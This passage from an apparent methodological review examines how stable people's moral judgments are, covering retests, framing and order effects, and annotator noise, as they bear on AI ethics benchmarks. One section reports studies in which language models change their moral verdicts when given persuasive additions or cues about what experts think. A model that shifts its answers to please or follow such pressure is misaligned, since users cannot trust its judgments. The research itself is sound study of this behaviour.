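A third group of 127 people answered the questionnaire three times. Depending on the topic, 13% to 20% of their answers switched between agreement and disagreement over the first 2.5 years, and 10% to 15% switched over the following year. These rates are close to the one-week rate for the dilemmas, even though people had far more time to change their views. The comparison is loose because the items and the people were different, but it suggests that much of the instability appears within days and does not keep growing.

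### From reversals to an error rate

The share of people who reverse a verdict is larger than the share of answers that are out of character, because either of two answers can be the odd one. Suppose an item has two possible answers, each person has a usual one, and each answer independently departs from it with probability e. Two answers from the same person then differ if the first departs and the second does not, or the other way round:

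chance that two answers differ = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this equal to .14 gives an e of about .076, so a reversal rate of 14% means that roughly one answer in thirteen differs from what the person usually thinks.

The figure of 7.6% assumes that everyone has the same e. If people differ, the average e must be higher to produce the same number of reversals. Suppose, at the extreme, that 72% of people always give the same answer and the other 28% toss a coin every time. The coin-tossers reverse half the time, which gives 14% reversals overall, but the average e is now also 14%. Nobody can depart from their usual answer more than half the time, or it would not be their usual answer, so the true average must be between 7.6% and 14%.

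Accounting for the midpoint of the seven-point scale raises the estimate slightly further, because a person who answered "neither" in either round could not count as having reversed. Since 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, people took a side both times in at most 89% of cases, and among those cases the reversal rate was at least 16%. This rate is the better figure for a benchmark with only two answers, and it implies an e of nearly 9% or more.

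### Choosing who gets a kidney

With only two answers per person, researchers can't tell whether everyone wavers a little or some people waver a lot. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected many more for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, but many dropped out, and the analysis covers only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

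Three of the repeated pairs in each study had an obvious answer. In the second study, more than 99% of choices on each of these pairs favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer 99.0% to 99.6% of the time.

The other three pairs were closer. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years, but could work only ten hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and was overweight, but had waited seven years and could work 30 hours. People chose patient A 63% of the time, and on average they gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Across the three close pairs in the second study, this average ranged from 86% to 88%. In the first study, it ranged from 90% to 95%, but only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided people much.

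A stability of 86% means that 14% of answers departed from the person's usual choice, a rate that corresponds to e. The reversal rate, which is how often two answers from the same person differ, is higher. If everyone had the same e of .14, it would be 24%. But people varied widely, from perfectly steady to no better than a coin toss, and with the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers to this pair would differ about a fifth of the time. That makes the pair as unstable as the gas dilemma, the least stable of the six.

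The share of a person's most common answer also overstates stability when there are few repeats, because whichever answer comes up more often by chance counts as the most common. With two repeats, a person who answers by tossing a coin scores 100% if the answers match and 50% if they differ, for an average of 75%, although the true figure is 50%. The same person would average about 62% over ten repeats and 59% over twenty. In the second study, people who completed every session saw each repeated pair twenty times, so the distortion there is small. A benchmark builder who can ask each question only twice should report the share of answer pairs that differ.

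Carelessness explains little of the wavering. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the close pairs, they also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 11 to 14 seconds, compared with 9 to 10 seconds for their usual ones.

Difficulty is a more likely cause. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients. On the close pairs, people were less stable when their scores for the two patients were nearly equal, with a correlation of .43 between the gap in scores and stability. But some of that correlation may come from how the weights were estimated. They were based on all of a person's choices, including those on the repeated pairs, so someone who kept switching between two patients would also tend to end up with similar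 scores for them.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients, not only the repeated ones. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. That gap is surprisingly small if people have settled views of their own. But simulated participants who followed one fixed rule reached only 89%, so training each model on so few choices could account for more than half of the disagreement between sessions. The models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably raised their agreement relative to that of the single-session models.

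### Retests of text labels

Benchmark items are usually short texts, and the closest evidence comes from retests on related tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks that included judging whether a message was offensive. Workers repeated their own label 74% of the time overall and also 74% of the time when judging offensiveness. The offensiveness result implies an e of at least 15%. Inconsistency was probably higher than it would be on ordinary data, because the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed. Even on these texts, two different workers gave the same label 67% of the time, only slightly less often than workers repeated their own.

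Harvey and colleagues recommend retests to separate ambiguity from subjectivity. An annotator with a settled view should repeat it, whereas one who finds the item unclear may not. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to confirm this by asking two experts to classify items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. The classifications did not match the patterns of agreement, but the experts also disagreed a lot with each other (kappas from .02 to .47). A small retest can therefore measure how much instability a dataset contains, but it is much weaker evidence about what causes the instability on a particular item.

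Even an expert's labels can be unstable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled the role of each episode, then repeated the task twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert had devised the seven labels and so knew them well, but the kappas between rounds were only .17 to .29. Because the study involved one person and a task unrelated to morality, the result is weak evidence of how unstable moral labels are.

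A quick check during annotation can't replace a retest. *MM-SCALE* (2026) collected moral ratings of actions on a five-point scale and asked annotators to confirm a rating when an AI model's rating differed by at least one point. Annotators changed their rating in 6.9% of the 5,284 scenarios where this happened. They were asked right after answering, and only when the ratings differed, so the figure reflects slips and second thoughts more than what people would answer a week later.

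### Whether unstable verdicts can be trusted

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think that instability casts doubt on moral judgments themselves. If someone judges on one day that the gas should be diverted and a week later that it should not, at most one of the verdicts can be correct. If nothing relevant has changed and there is no independent way to tell which is correct, the person has no good reason to trust either. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, but here neither side can be dismissed as the worse judge, because both are the same person. The problem is most serious for philosophers who test moral theories against verdicts on particular cases, or who hold that some moral intuitions need no support from argument.

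Rehren offers the analogy of a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of which are faulty. Nobody should trust a thermometer picked from the box at random without checking it against something else. But if the faults are unrelated, several thermometers together give a good idea of the temperature, and several answers on different days should likewise reveal a person's usual view. That view may still be wrong, and retesting can't detect an error that someone repeats every time, so the reversals give only a minimum error rate. If the dilemmas have correct answers, each pair of conflicting verdicts contains at least one mistake, so with 14% of pairs in conflict, at least 7% of all the verdicts are mistaken.

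Philosophers disagree about how much error in moral judgment is acceptable. Rehren quotes Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who wrote that she might accept her moral judgments being "off-track 20% of the time". Rehren replies that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even war, and that nobody would accept such a rate in science, where the stakes are often lower. The data are compatible with both positions, and which is right probably depends on how the judgment will be used.

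The instability may also come from the survey rather than from people's morals. Participants paid a dollar to judge hypothetical deaths may not think as hard as they would in a real emergency, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that their results may partly reflect this kind of measurement error. Everyday moral judgment may therefore be more stable than the results suggest, but similar surveys would still give a benchmark unstable labels.

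Critics can also object that the dilemmas are artificial and deliberately hard. The questionnaire results count against this objection, since people reverse their answers to plain moral statements about as often. The kidney study partly supports it, because people hardly ever changed their answers on the pairs with an obvious answer. Instability depends heavily on how many of a dataset's items are hard to decide, so a benchmark builder can't use the 14% figure from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and has to retest a sample of the benchmark's own items.

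Finally, a person who switches may be nearly indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney can choose A one day and B the next without contradiction, because neither choice implies that the other patient has a weaker claim. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility, and the longer response times fit it. They add that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney, so a system that learns from such choices should represent the chooser's indifference explicitly. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the six dilemmas, where people could answer "neither" and the typical reversal covered more than half the scale. In a benchmark with only two answers, an indifferent annotator must choose one.

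## Measuring the effect of wording, framing and order

A retest that repeats each item word for word can't show whether verdicts depend on the wording. Suppose the birthday story says the man "abandoned" his sister's dinner, and readers would be more lenient if it said he "missed" it. Every annotator reads the harsher word in every round, so their answers could be unanimous and stable and still depend on it.

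When a benchmark presents each item in only one wording, a framing effect becomes a bias that all its annotators share. Adding annotators does not remove this bias, and the bias does not change the highest score the benchmark can support, so researchers can detect it only by having people judge more than one version of an item.

### One version each or both versions

In a between-person design, each person sees one randomly chosen version, and the researchers compare the groups. In a within-person design, everyone judges both versions.

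Suppose 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 45% approve under another, in groups large enough to rule out chance. At least 15% of people would switch their answer if the wording changed, and the share could be higher. Both populations below would produce these approval rates.

| | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve under both wordings | 45% | 5% |
| Approve only under the first | 15% | 55% |
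| Approve only under the second | 0% | 40% |
| Approve under neither | 40% | 0% |
| Would switch | 15% | 95% |

In the right-hand column almost everyone switches, but in opposite directions, so most of the switches cancel out. In general, if the approval rates are p and q, the share who would switch is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Counting the switchers requires a within-person design, because a between-person design can't narrow this range however many people take part.

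Changing the wording of a case can move two groups' judgments in opposite directions. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tabulates results from earlier experiments, including one about a traveller who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the traveller was "you", 19% of non-philosophers and 36% of philosophers thought that he was obliged to shoot. When he was "Jim", the figures were 53% and 9%. In a panel with equal numbers of both groups, the share would have risen only from 27.5% to 31%, and the wording would have seemed to have little effect.

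A within-person count has a flaw of its own, since it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. In the one-week retest by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint although only the characters' names had changed. Researchers therefore need a control group that sees the same wording twice, at the same interval. Let r be the share of that group whose answers differ, s the share whose answers differ between wordings, and f the share of people whose usual answer really depends on the wording. If everyone is equally prone to stray answers, then:

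s = f(1 − r) + (1 − f)r, and so f = (s − r) / (1 − 2r)

If 30% of people switch between wordings and 14% switch without any change of wording, then f, the share of people affected by the wording, is .16/.72, or about 22%. Subtracting 14% from 30% gives 16%, which is a little low because random switching sometimes cancels out a real framing effect.

People who recognise an item may also adjust their second answer to match the first. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again. Their inconsistency fell by 23% when both rounds showed the cases on separate screens, and by 38% when the second round showed each pair side by side. Asking people whether their first answers were consistent brought the reduction to 48%, although the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. A benchmark builder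 who shows both versions together therefore learns what people think when they can compare them, which ordinary annotators can't do.

In the first round, 62% of the paired ratings differed. This figure counts any difference at all, so it does not measure the size of the framing effect, and the average gap was only about one point. A good part of the 62% is probably ordinary instability, because 49% of ratings in the one-week retest changed with the wording essentially fixed. The two studies used different scales and cases, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a valid estimate of the framing effect.

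In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) make the case for showing each person both versions. They tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also wrote that all earlier work on moral framing had shown each person only one version. That seems too strong, since a review co-written by Sinnott-Armstrong and published the same year found 19 articles with within-person results. But it found 86 with between-person results, so there is still little evidence on how many individuals change their judgment when the framing changes.

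### How much wording matters

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is the largest summary of the evidence on framing, combining 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same outcomes either positively, as lives saved for example, or negatively, as lives lost. Most follow a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One program has a certain result, and the other is a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. The certain program was favoured by 72% of participants when 200 people would be "saved", but by 22% when the same result was described as 400 people who "would die". If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants' answers must have depended on the description.

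The average effect across all the between-person studies was d = 0.50, meaning the groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation. The within-person studies gave 0.67, but this figure is based on a different standard deviation, so it doesn't show a larger effect. Small studies with weak results were suspiciously rare. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to fill the gap, the between-person estimate fell to 0.22.

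The effect of such a shift on a gold label depends on how divided people are. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would move an evenly split item to about 59 to 41, and a d of 0.50 would move it to about 69 to 31. On an item with 90% agreement, the same shifts would lower agreement to 86% and 78%, so the majority label would stay the same.

These conversions are only a rough guide for a benchmark of everyday stories, because around 85% of the results came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. The results that did not involve a risk to human life had a d of 0.43, which is not reliably different from the 0.51 for the rest, but there were only 25 of them.

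Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, looked beyond the disease problem to the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. People were more willing to agree with diverting it when the wording described saving the five than when it described killing the one. In both versions, people knew that diverting the trolley would save five people and kill one, so a missed fact can't explain the difference.

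The choice of moral term in a question may affect people's judgments less than the wording of the scenario does. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked 740 people online how much they agreed that 15 acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of these words, and for half of them "morally" came before it. On a nine-point scale where higher ratings meant stronger disapproval, the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57, with a larger drop for disgusting acts, from 4.09 to 3.37.

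O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare studies that use different words, partly because the changes they found for disgusting and victimless acts did not move average ratings across the midpoint of the scale. This is less reassuring for a benchmark builder than for a psychologist who compares averages, because some individual ratings can cross the midpoint even when the average does not. The words also differ in meaning, since a person can act wrongly out of honest ignorance without deserving blame. A builder should therefore choose the word that matches what the labels represent and use it for both people and models.

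The answer format can even reverse a ranking. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who rated two killings separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, the ranking reversed. A dataset of single ratings and a dataset of paired choices could therefore give opposite rankings of the same two acts.

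### Order effects

O'Hara and colleagues found that the order of the trolley cases mattered more than the choice of adjective. One group first judged diverting the trolley onto a side track. They then judged the loop case, where the side track rejoins the main line and the one person's body stops the trolley, and finally the footbridge case, where someone pushes a man into the trolley's path. The other group judged the same cases in reverse. Average disapproval was 3.73 in the first group and 4.90 in the second, a difference about three times the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" across all 15 acts.

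Order affected the loop case much more than the push in the footbridge case. Averaged over the different question words, disapproval in the loop case was about 3.0 when it followed the side track and 4.9 when it followed the footbridge, while disapproval of the push changed by only 0.4. People who have just condemned the push seem to see the loop as a similar act, whereas the push looks bad wherever it comes in the order. In an experiment that Demaree-Cotton lists, order reversed the majority view of the loop case. After the footbridge, 56% denied that diverting the trolley was permissible, compared with 34% after the side track.

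Order does not always matter. Petrinovich and O'Neill found an order effect in a series that used a single kind of dilemma, but no major effect in two other series that used different dilemmas. Order may therefore affect answers less in a benchmark that mixes unrelated stories than in one that presents several variations of the same story in a row.

These effects also influence trained ethicists. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked people to compare a harmful act with an equally harmful omission, such as taking someone's oxygen versus not giving them any. The percentages below, from Demaree-Cotton's table, show what share of people judged the two equally good or bad.

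| Group | Oxygen: act first | Oxygen: omission first | Vest: act first | Vest: omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

The nine-point shift among ethicists on the oxygen pair could be chance, but their 21-point shift on the vest pair was the largest in the table. Order also affected the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. The share who agreed that killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect was 62% or 46%, depending on which scenarios they had seen first. The other academics showed no reliable shift on this principle, and non-academics moved seven points in the opposite direction. Philosophers may be better at deriving a principle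 from their verdicts on cases, in which case their training extends the order effect from their verdicts to their principles.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) followed up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. Neither the delay nor familiarity with the problems reduced the effects. A benchmark builder who replaces crowdworkers with ethicists should therefore still vary the order of the items.

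### Whether framing makes moral judgments unreliable

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses such results against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments need no support from other beliefs. Like verdicts that change from week to week, opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same act can't both be right. Because framing effects arise in many circumstances, and people ought to know this, he concludes that moral judgments made in those circumstances need independent confirmation before anyone is justified in relying on them.

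Demaree-Cotton replies that a framing effect doesn't show that error is likely, because that depends on how often the frame decides the verdict. In one of her examples, a man lies to sell a faulty car to either a stranger or a friend. Of the people who read the stranger version first, 88% thought it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She infers that 22% of people would have switched and 78% would not. Across the significant effects in her table, the share who would not have switched averages 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error, so Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% may well be good enough for provisional trust. She adds that most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas, and that people may be steadier on everyday questions about which they have firm opinions.

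McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show what share of people would switch. By the formula above, the share in the car story could be from 22% to 46%. Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes that nobody moves against the trend, but the story about the captives suggests that some people do. Her 80% is therefore the highest stability consistent with the averages.

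The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute in Sinnott-Armstrong's favour. Even if 46% of people switched, only half of their verdicts would have to be wrong, so the minimum error rate would be 23%. Some of the switching would also be ordinary retest instability, and published studies probably exaggerate framing effects. Whether the remaining error is acceptable depends on what is at stake, as McDonald and colleagues themselves say.

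On Sinnott-Armstrong's reading, a gold label from a single wording is not good evidence of what is right until something else confirms it, whereas on Demaree-Cotton's, a builder may trust it provisionally. But even on her reading, the label on a close item can depend on the wording. In the 60% and 45% example, she would say that 85% of people keep their verdict, yet the majority reverses. A panel of seven would label the item "acceptable" 71% of the time under the first wording and 39% under the second.

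A between-person design is enough when the labels represent a majority or a label distribution, because what matters then is the difference between groups. The number of people who switch their verdicts matters when the labels represent one individual's views, or when someone wants to treat each verdict as evidence about morality.

Joshua Knobe proposes a different interpretation in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025). He notes that framing effects replicate well, and suggests that people may have several stable intuitions that contradict one another, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer knows about it. If so, each wording would produce its own label every time the survey was repeated, and the builder would have to decide which description of the act the benchmark is about.

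### Models are sensitive to wording too

Wording affects models' answers as well as people's, so a single version of an item can't show whether a mismatch between them comes from wording's effect on the people, its effect on the model, or a real difference in judgment. In the example below, the majority approves of an act under the first wording and disapproves under the second.

| | First wording | Second wording | Matches |
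|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | Acceptable | Not acceptable | |
| Model A | Acceptable | Acceptable | 1 of 2 |
| Model B | Acceptable | Not acceptable | 2 of 2 |
| Model C | Not acceptable | Acceptable | 0 of 2 |

A benchmark that uses only the first wording can't distinguish A from B, and it makes C seem to simply disapprove of the act. If the benchmark uses both wordings, B gets the best score because it is inconsistent in the same way as people, and A loses a point for being consistent.

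Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) documented one such reaction, which they call yes-no bias. According to Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models asked "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" separately answer yes to both or no to both far more often than human sensitivity to framing would explain. Huang points out that the answer "no" is at once a verdict, a word and a place on the page, and that the model might be biased toward any of the three.

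To separate them, Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, about 1.35 million trials in all. The prompts varied the question and whether "yes" or "no" came first. For each order, Huang measured how often the model endorsed an act when endorsing it required "yes", minus how often it did so when endorsing it required "no". Call this gap d. A model that always answers "no" has a d of −1, and one that treats the two questions as opposites has a d of 0. The gap with "yes" first then splits into two parts:

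position effect = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

word effect = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning off, d was −.91 with "yes" first. The word effect was −.70 and the position effect was −.21, which implies a d of −.49 with "no" first. The model was biased toward the word "no" and, less strongly, toward whichever option came last.

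Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This revealed another bias, towards affirming whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had a d of only −.08, which could be chance, but its bias towards affirming was +.42 out of a maximum of 1. An evaluator who only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have judged this model unbiased. Every configuration showed at least one kind of bias. With so many estimates, some would show bias by chance, but the largest biases are too big to be due to chance.

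Letting models state their decisions in their own words avoided much of the problem. A second model classified the decisions, and classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The median correlation between the decisions and the models' graded ratings of the same acts was .87.

Models also change their moral answers when told what other people think. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer to items from ETHICS. With strongly worded cues, the models gave up 37.1% of the answers that matched the label and corrected 36.8% of those that did not. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction. But before any pressure, the models had matched only 50.3% of the labels on these two-choice items, which is no better than guessing.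 If the models could not tell which answer matched the label, the two rates would be expected to be equal.

The most extensive test on everyday stories is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that SCRUPLES also used, and had a model produce nearly 30,000 altered versions. Four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault. In a smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions instead of the stories.

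| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model | 22.5% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
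| Giving no instructions or fixed answers | 55.0% |

The last figure is partly an artefact, because another model had to classify the free-form advice, and two people who tried the same task on a sample with many hard cases agreed on only 66% of the answers. The persuasive additions also supply new information, so a model might reasonably respond to them. The additions did not always work as intended. In one story a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When he added "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him.

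Small edits probably do cause some flips, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as harmless because the models also disagreed with themselves on an average of 8.3% of unaltered stories. The 8.3% is how often three runs on the same unaltered story were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a single answer to the edited story that differs from the majority of those three runs. With two possible verdicts, a single new run on an unaltered story would differ from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to be unanimous, so the baseline to compare with the flip rate is roughly 3% to 6%. For GPT-4.1, the baseline is below 3% and the flip rate is 7.3%.

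The effect of retelling the story clearly exceeds any such baseline. Part of the effect may be reasonable, since readers have grounds to distrust a narrator who is defending their own conduct, and a third-person version removes those grounds. However, 21.3% of verdicts also flipped when the story stayed in the first person and lost only the forum's style. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories and found the central conflict intact in all of them. But the study compares each model only with itself, so it can't show whether people's verdicts would have changed on the same stories. To find out, a benchmark builder would have to collect human verdicts on both versions of each story and compare them with the model's verdict on the same version.

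## Measuring disagreement between annotators and finding its causes

Even when every annotator reads the same story in the same wording and order, some will blame the man who cancelled his sister's birthday dinner and others will not. A 4 to 3 vote on that item could come from a misreading, a lasting difference in values, or judgments that change when the same person is asked again. It could also arise because the story doesn't say whether the sister had other guests, and annotators made different assumptions about that.

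Because these four causes call for different remedies, it is worth testing for each.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or misreading | Attention checks, such as items with an obvious answer or questions about the facts of the story | The dissenters fail the checks |
| Missing facts | Ask what each annotator assumed, then state the fact and ask for a new verdict | People who assumed different things gave different verdicts, and stating the fact brings them together |
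| Stable moral differences | Repeat the item, ask for reasons and compare groups of annotators | People repeat their own verdicts and stand by their reasons, but still disagree with one another |
| Retest instability | Repeat the item | People disagree with themselves about as often as with one another |

### Running the tests

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined several of these tests, though not on moral items. Annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. Some pairs were identical, as an attention check, and others reappeared after a long delay in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between annotators was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles rating scales and missing answers, was .61 for similarity of form and .33 for similarity of meaning. The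 annotators seem to have had consistent but different standards for when two texts mean the same thing. But the study measured consistency over time and agreement between annotators differently, so the results don't show how much of the disagreement was stable.

A fairer comparison uses the same measure for both. Let p be the chance that a particular person answers "wrong" to an item on any given day. Averaged over people:

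disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = 2 × variance of p

A single round of votes looks the same whether people hold opposing fixed views or answer at random. If half of a population always answers "wrong" and the other half never does, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time, but each person gives the same answer when asked again. If everyone tosses a coin instead, two people still disagree 50% of the time, and one person's answers to the same question also differ 50% of the time.

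In the two-week retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, workers changed their own label 26% of the time and differed from one another 33% of the time. Stable differences between workers therefore account for only about seven of those 33 percentage points. They could account for a larger share of disagreement about moral verdicts, but benchmark builders who skip the retest will tend to overestimate that share.

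Missing facts are harder to detect, because annotators may not notice that they have filled a gap. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some annotators treat a plausible but unstated detail as implied and others don't, so reasonable annotators can disagree. For the birthday item, a builder could ask, "Who else did you think was at the dinner?" If those who pictured the sister alone blame the man and the rest do not, the next step is to add the guest list to the item and collect new verdicts.

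Extra information does not always change a moral verdict. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* compared people's answers to questions about dilemmas with and without the accompanying scenario. Without the scenario, people were less willing to choose the action with the better total outcome, but their average moral judgment was about the same. Individual judgments could have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, but the result suggests that benchmark builders should test clarifications with the exact question their benchmark asks.

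Asking for reasons can expose mistakes that attention checks miss. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels on 500 inference items, and later judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after annotators reviewed their own work, and 1.28 remained after peer review. The items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the averages would be lower for ordinary data. Even so, annotators judged some of their own labels to be errors, and disagreement remained after those errors were removed.

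Chew and colleagues analysed the same data. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the labels themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. The lower rate of self-rejection is more informative because it means people who went against the consensus on these items usually stood by their labels.

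Comparing groups of annotators can reveal disagreement that comes from their backgrounds. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, and found that knowing their gender, ethnicity and education improved the predictions. They then replaced the real annotators' details with 28 invented combinations of gender and ethnicity. If the predicted disagreement hardly changes, the text itself is probably controversial, but if it changes a lot, the original panel may have been unrepresentative. These are only predictions, so a benchmark builder should confirm them with real people.

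Demographic groups can also be too coarse to explain moral disagreement. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) scored annotators on five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and found no significant relationship between the scores and demographic traits. Two women of the same age may disagree about promises more than the average man and woman do. Grouping annotators by their answers to a moral questionnaire is therefore likely to reveal differences that grouping them by age or gender would miss.

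### Splitting the variance

When annotators give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a benchmark builder can measure how much each kind of difference between them contributes to their disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein propose a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases independently. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* summarises a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

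*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) defines the book's three kinds of noise. Level noise occurs when some judges are harsher than others across all cases. Pattern noise depends on the combination of judge and case, as when one reviewer is hard on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is another name for retest instability.

In the invented example below, four annotators rate the wrongness of cancelling a birthday dinner and of reading a partner's private messages. They rate both acts on a ten-point scale, once a week for two weeks.

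| Annotator | Dinner, weeks 1 and 2 | Messages, weeks 1 and 2 | Average of all four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7 | 4, 6 | 6.5 |
| B | 3, 5 | 10, 8 | 6.5 |
| C | 5, 7 | 4, 2 | 4.5 |
| D | 3, 1 | 6, 8 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A's ratings average 6.5, one point above the overall average, so A is one point more severe than the group. The dinner averages 5, so severity alone would lead A to rate it 6. A's two ratings of the dinner average 8, and the extra two points are A's particular reaction to this act. The two ratings were 9 and 7, and the one-point difference between each rating and their average is occasion noise.

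The same three steps give deviations of one, two and one point for every annotator and act. The average squared deviations add up:

total noise² = level² + stable pattern² + occasion² = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6

*Precision in the Face of Noise* explains that the book's own formula, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², has only two terms because it counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Here that gives 6 = 1 + 5, which describes only these 16 ratings. To estimate the split for a whole population, researchers fit a mixed-effects model, which corrects for the small number of people and repeats. Chew and colleagues do this for right-or-wrong labels by adding the components on the log-odds scale.

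Two-thirds of the noise in the example comes from stable patterns, where moral disagreement is most likely to appear. A and C care more about the broken promise, while B and D care more about privacy. Level noise is harder to interpret, since A and B may have stricter morals or may just tend to give higher ratings. A stable pattern can also have a cause other than moral disagreement, such as an annotator misreading the same story in the same way twice.

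If the annotators had answered only in week 1, nobody could separate stable patterns from occasion noise. Most published audits have this limitation. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, for instance, reviewers rated how preventable patients' deaths were. On one scale in the UK data, differences between cases accounted for 27% of the variance and reviewers' general severity for 14%. The remaining 58% combined reviewers' reactions to particular cases with differences between repeat readings.

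Readers also have to check what a published figure measures. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications and attributed only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement to stable reviewer tendencies. They measured disagreement as each reviewer's distance from the average score, in either direction, so this percentage could be small even if level noise was large. A reviewer who always scores one point above the average and another who always scores one point below it have the same distance, so the measure misses the difference in their severity.

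Kejriwal and colleagues use a modified measure of pattern noise in their audit of commonsense benchmarks. They calculate the standard deviation of the labels on each item, then take the standard deviation of those figures across items. The result is zero when everyone agrees, as they intended, but it is also zero when annotators split evenly on every item, because all the items then have the same standard deviation.

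### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, without an answer key:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional label.
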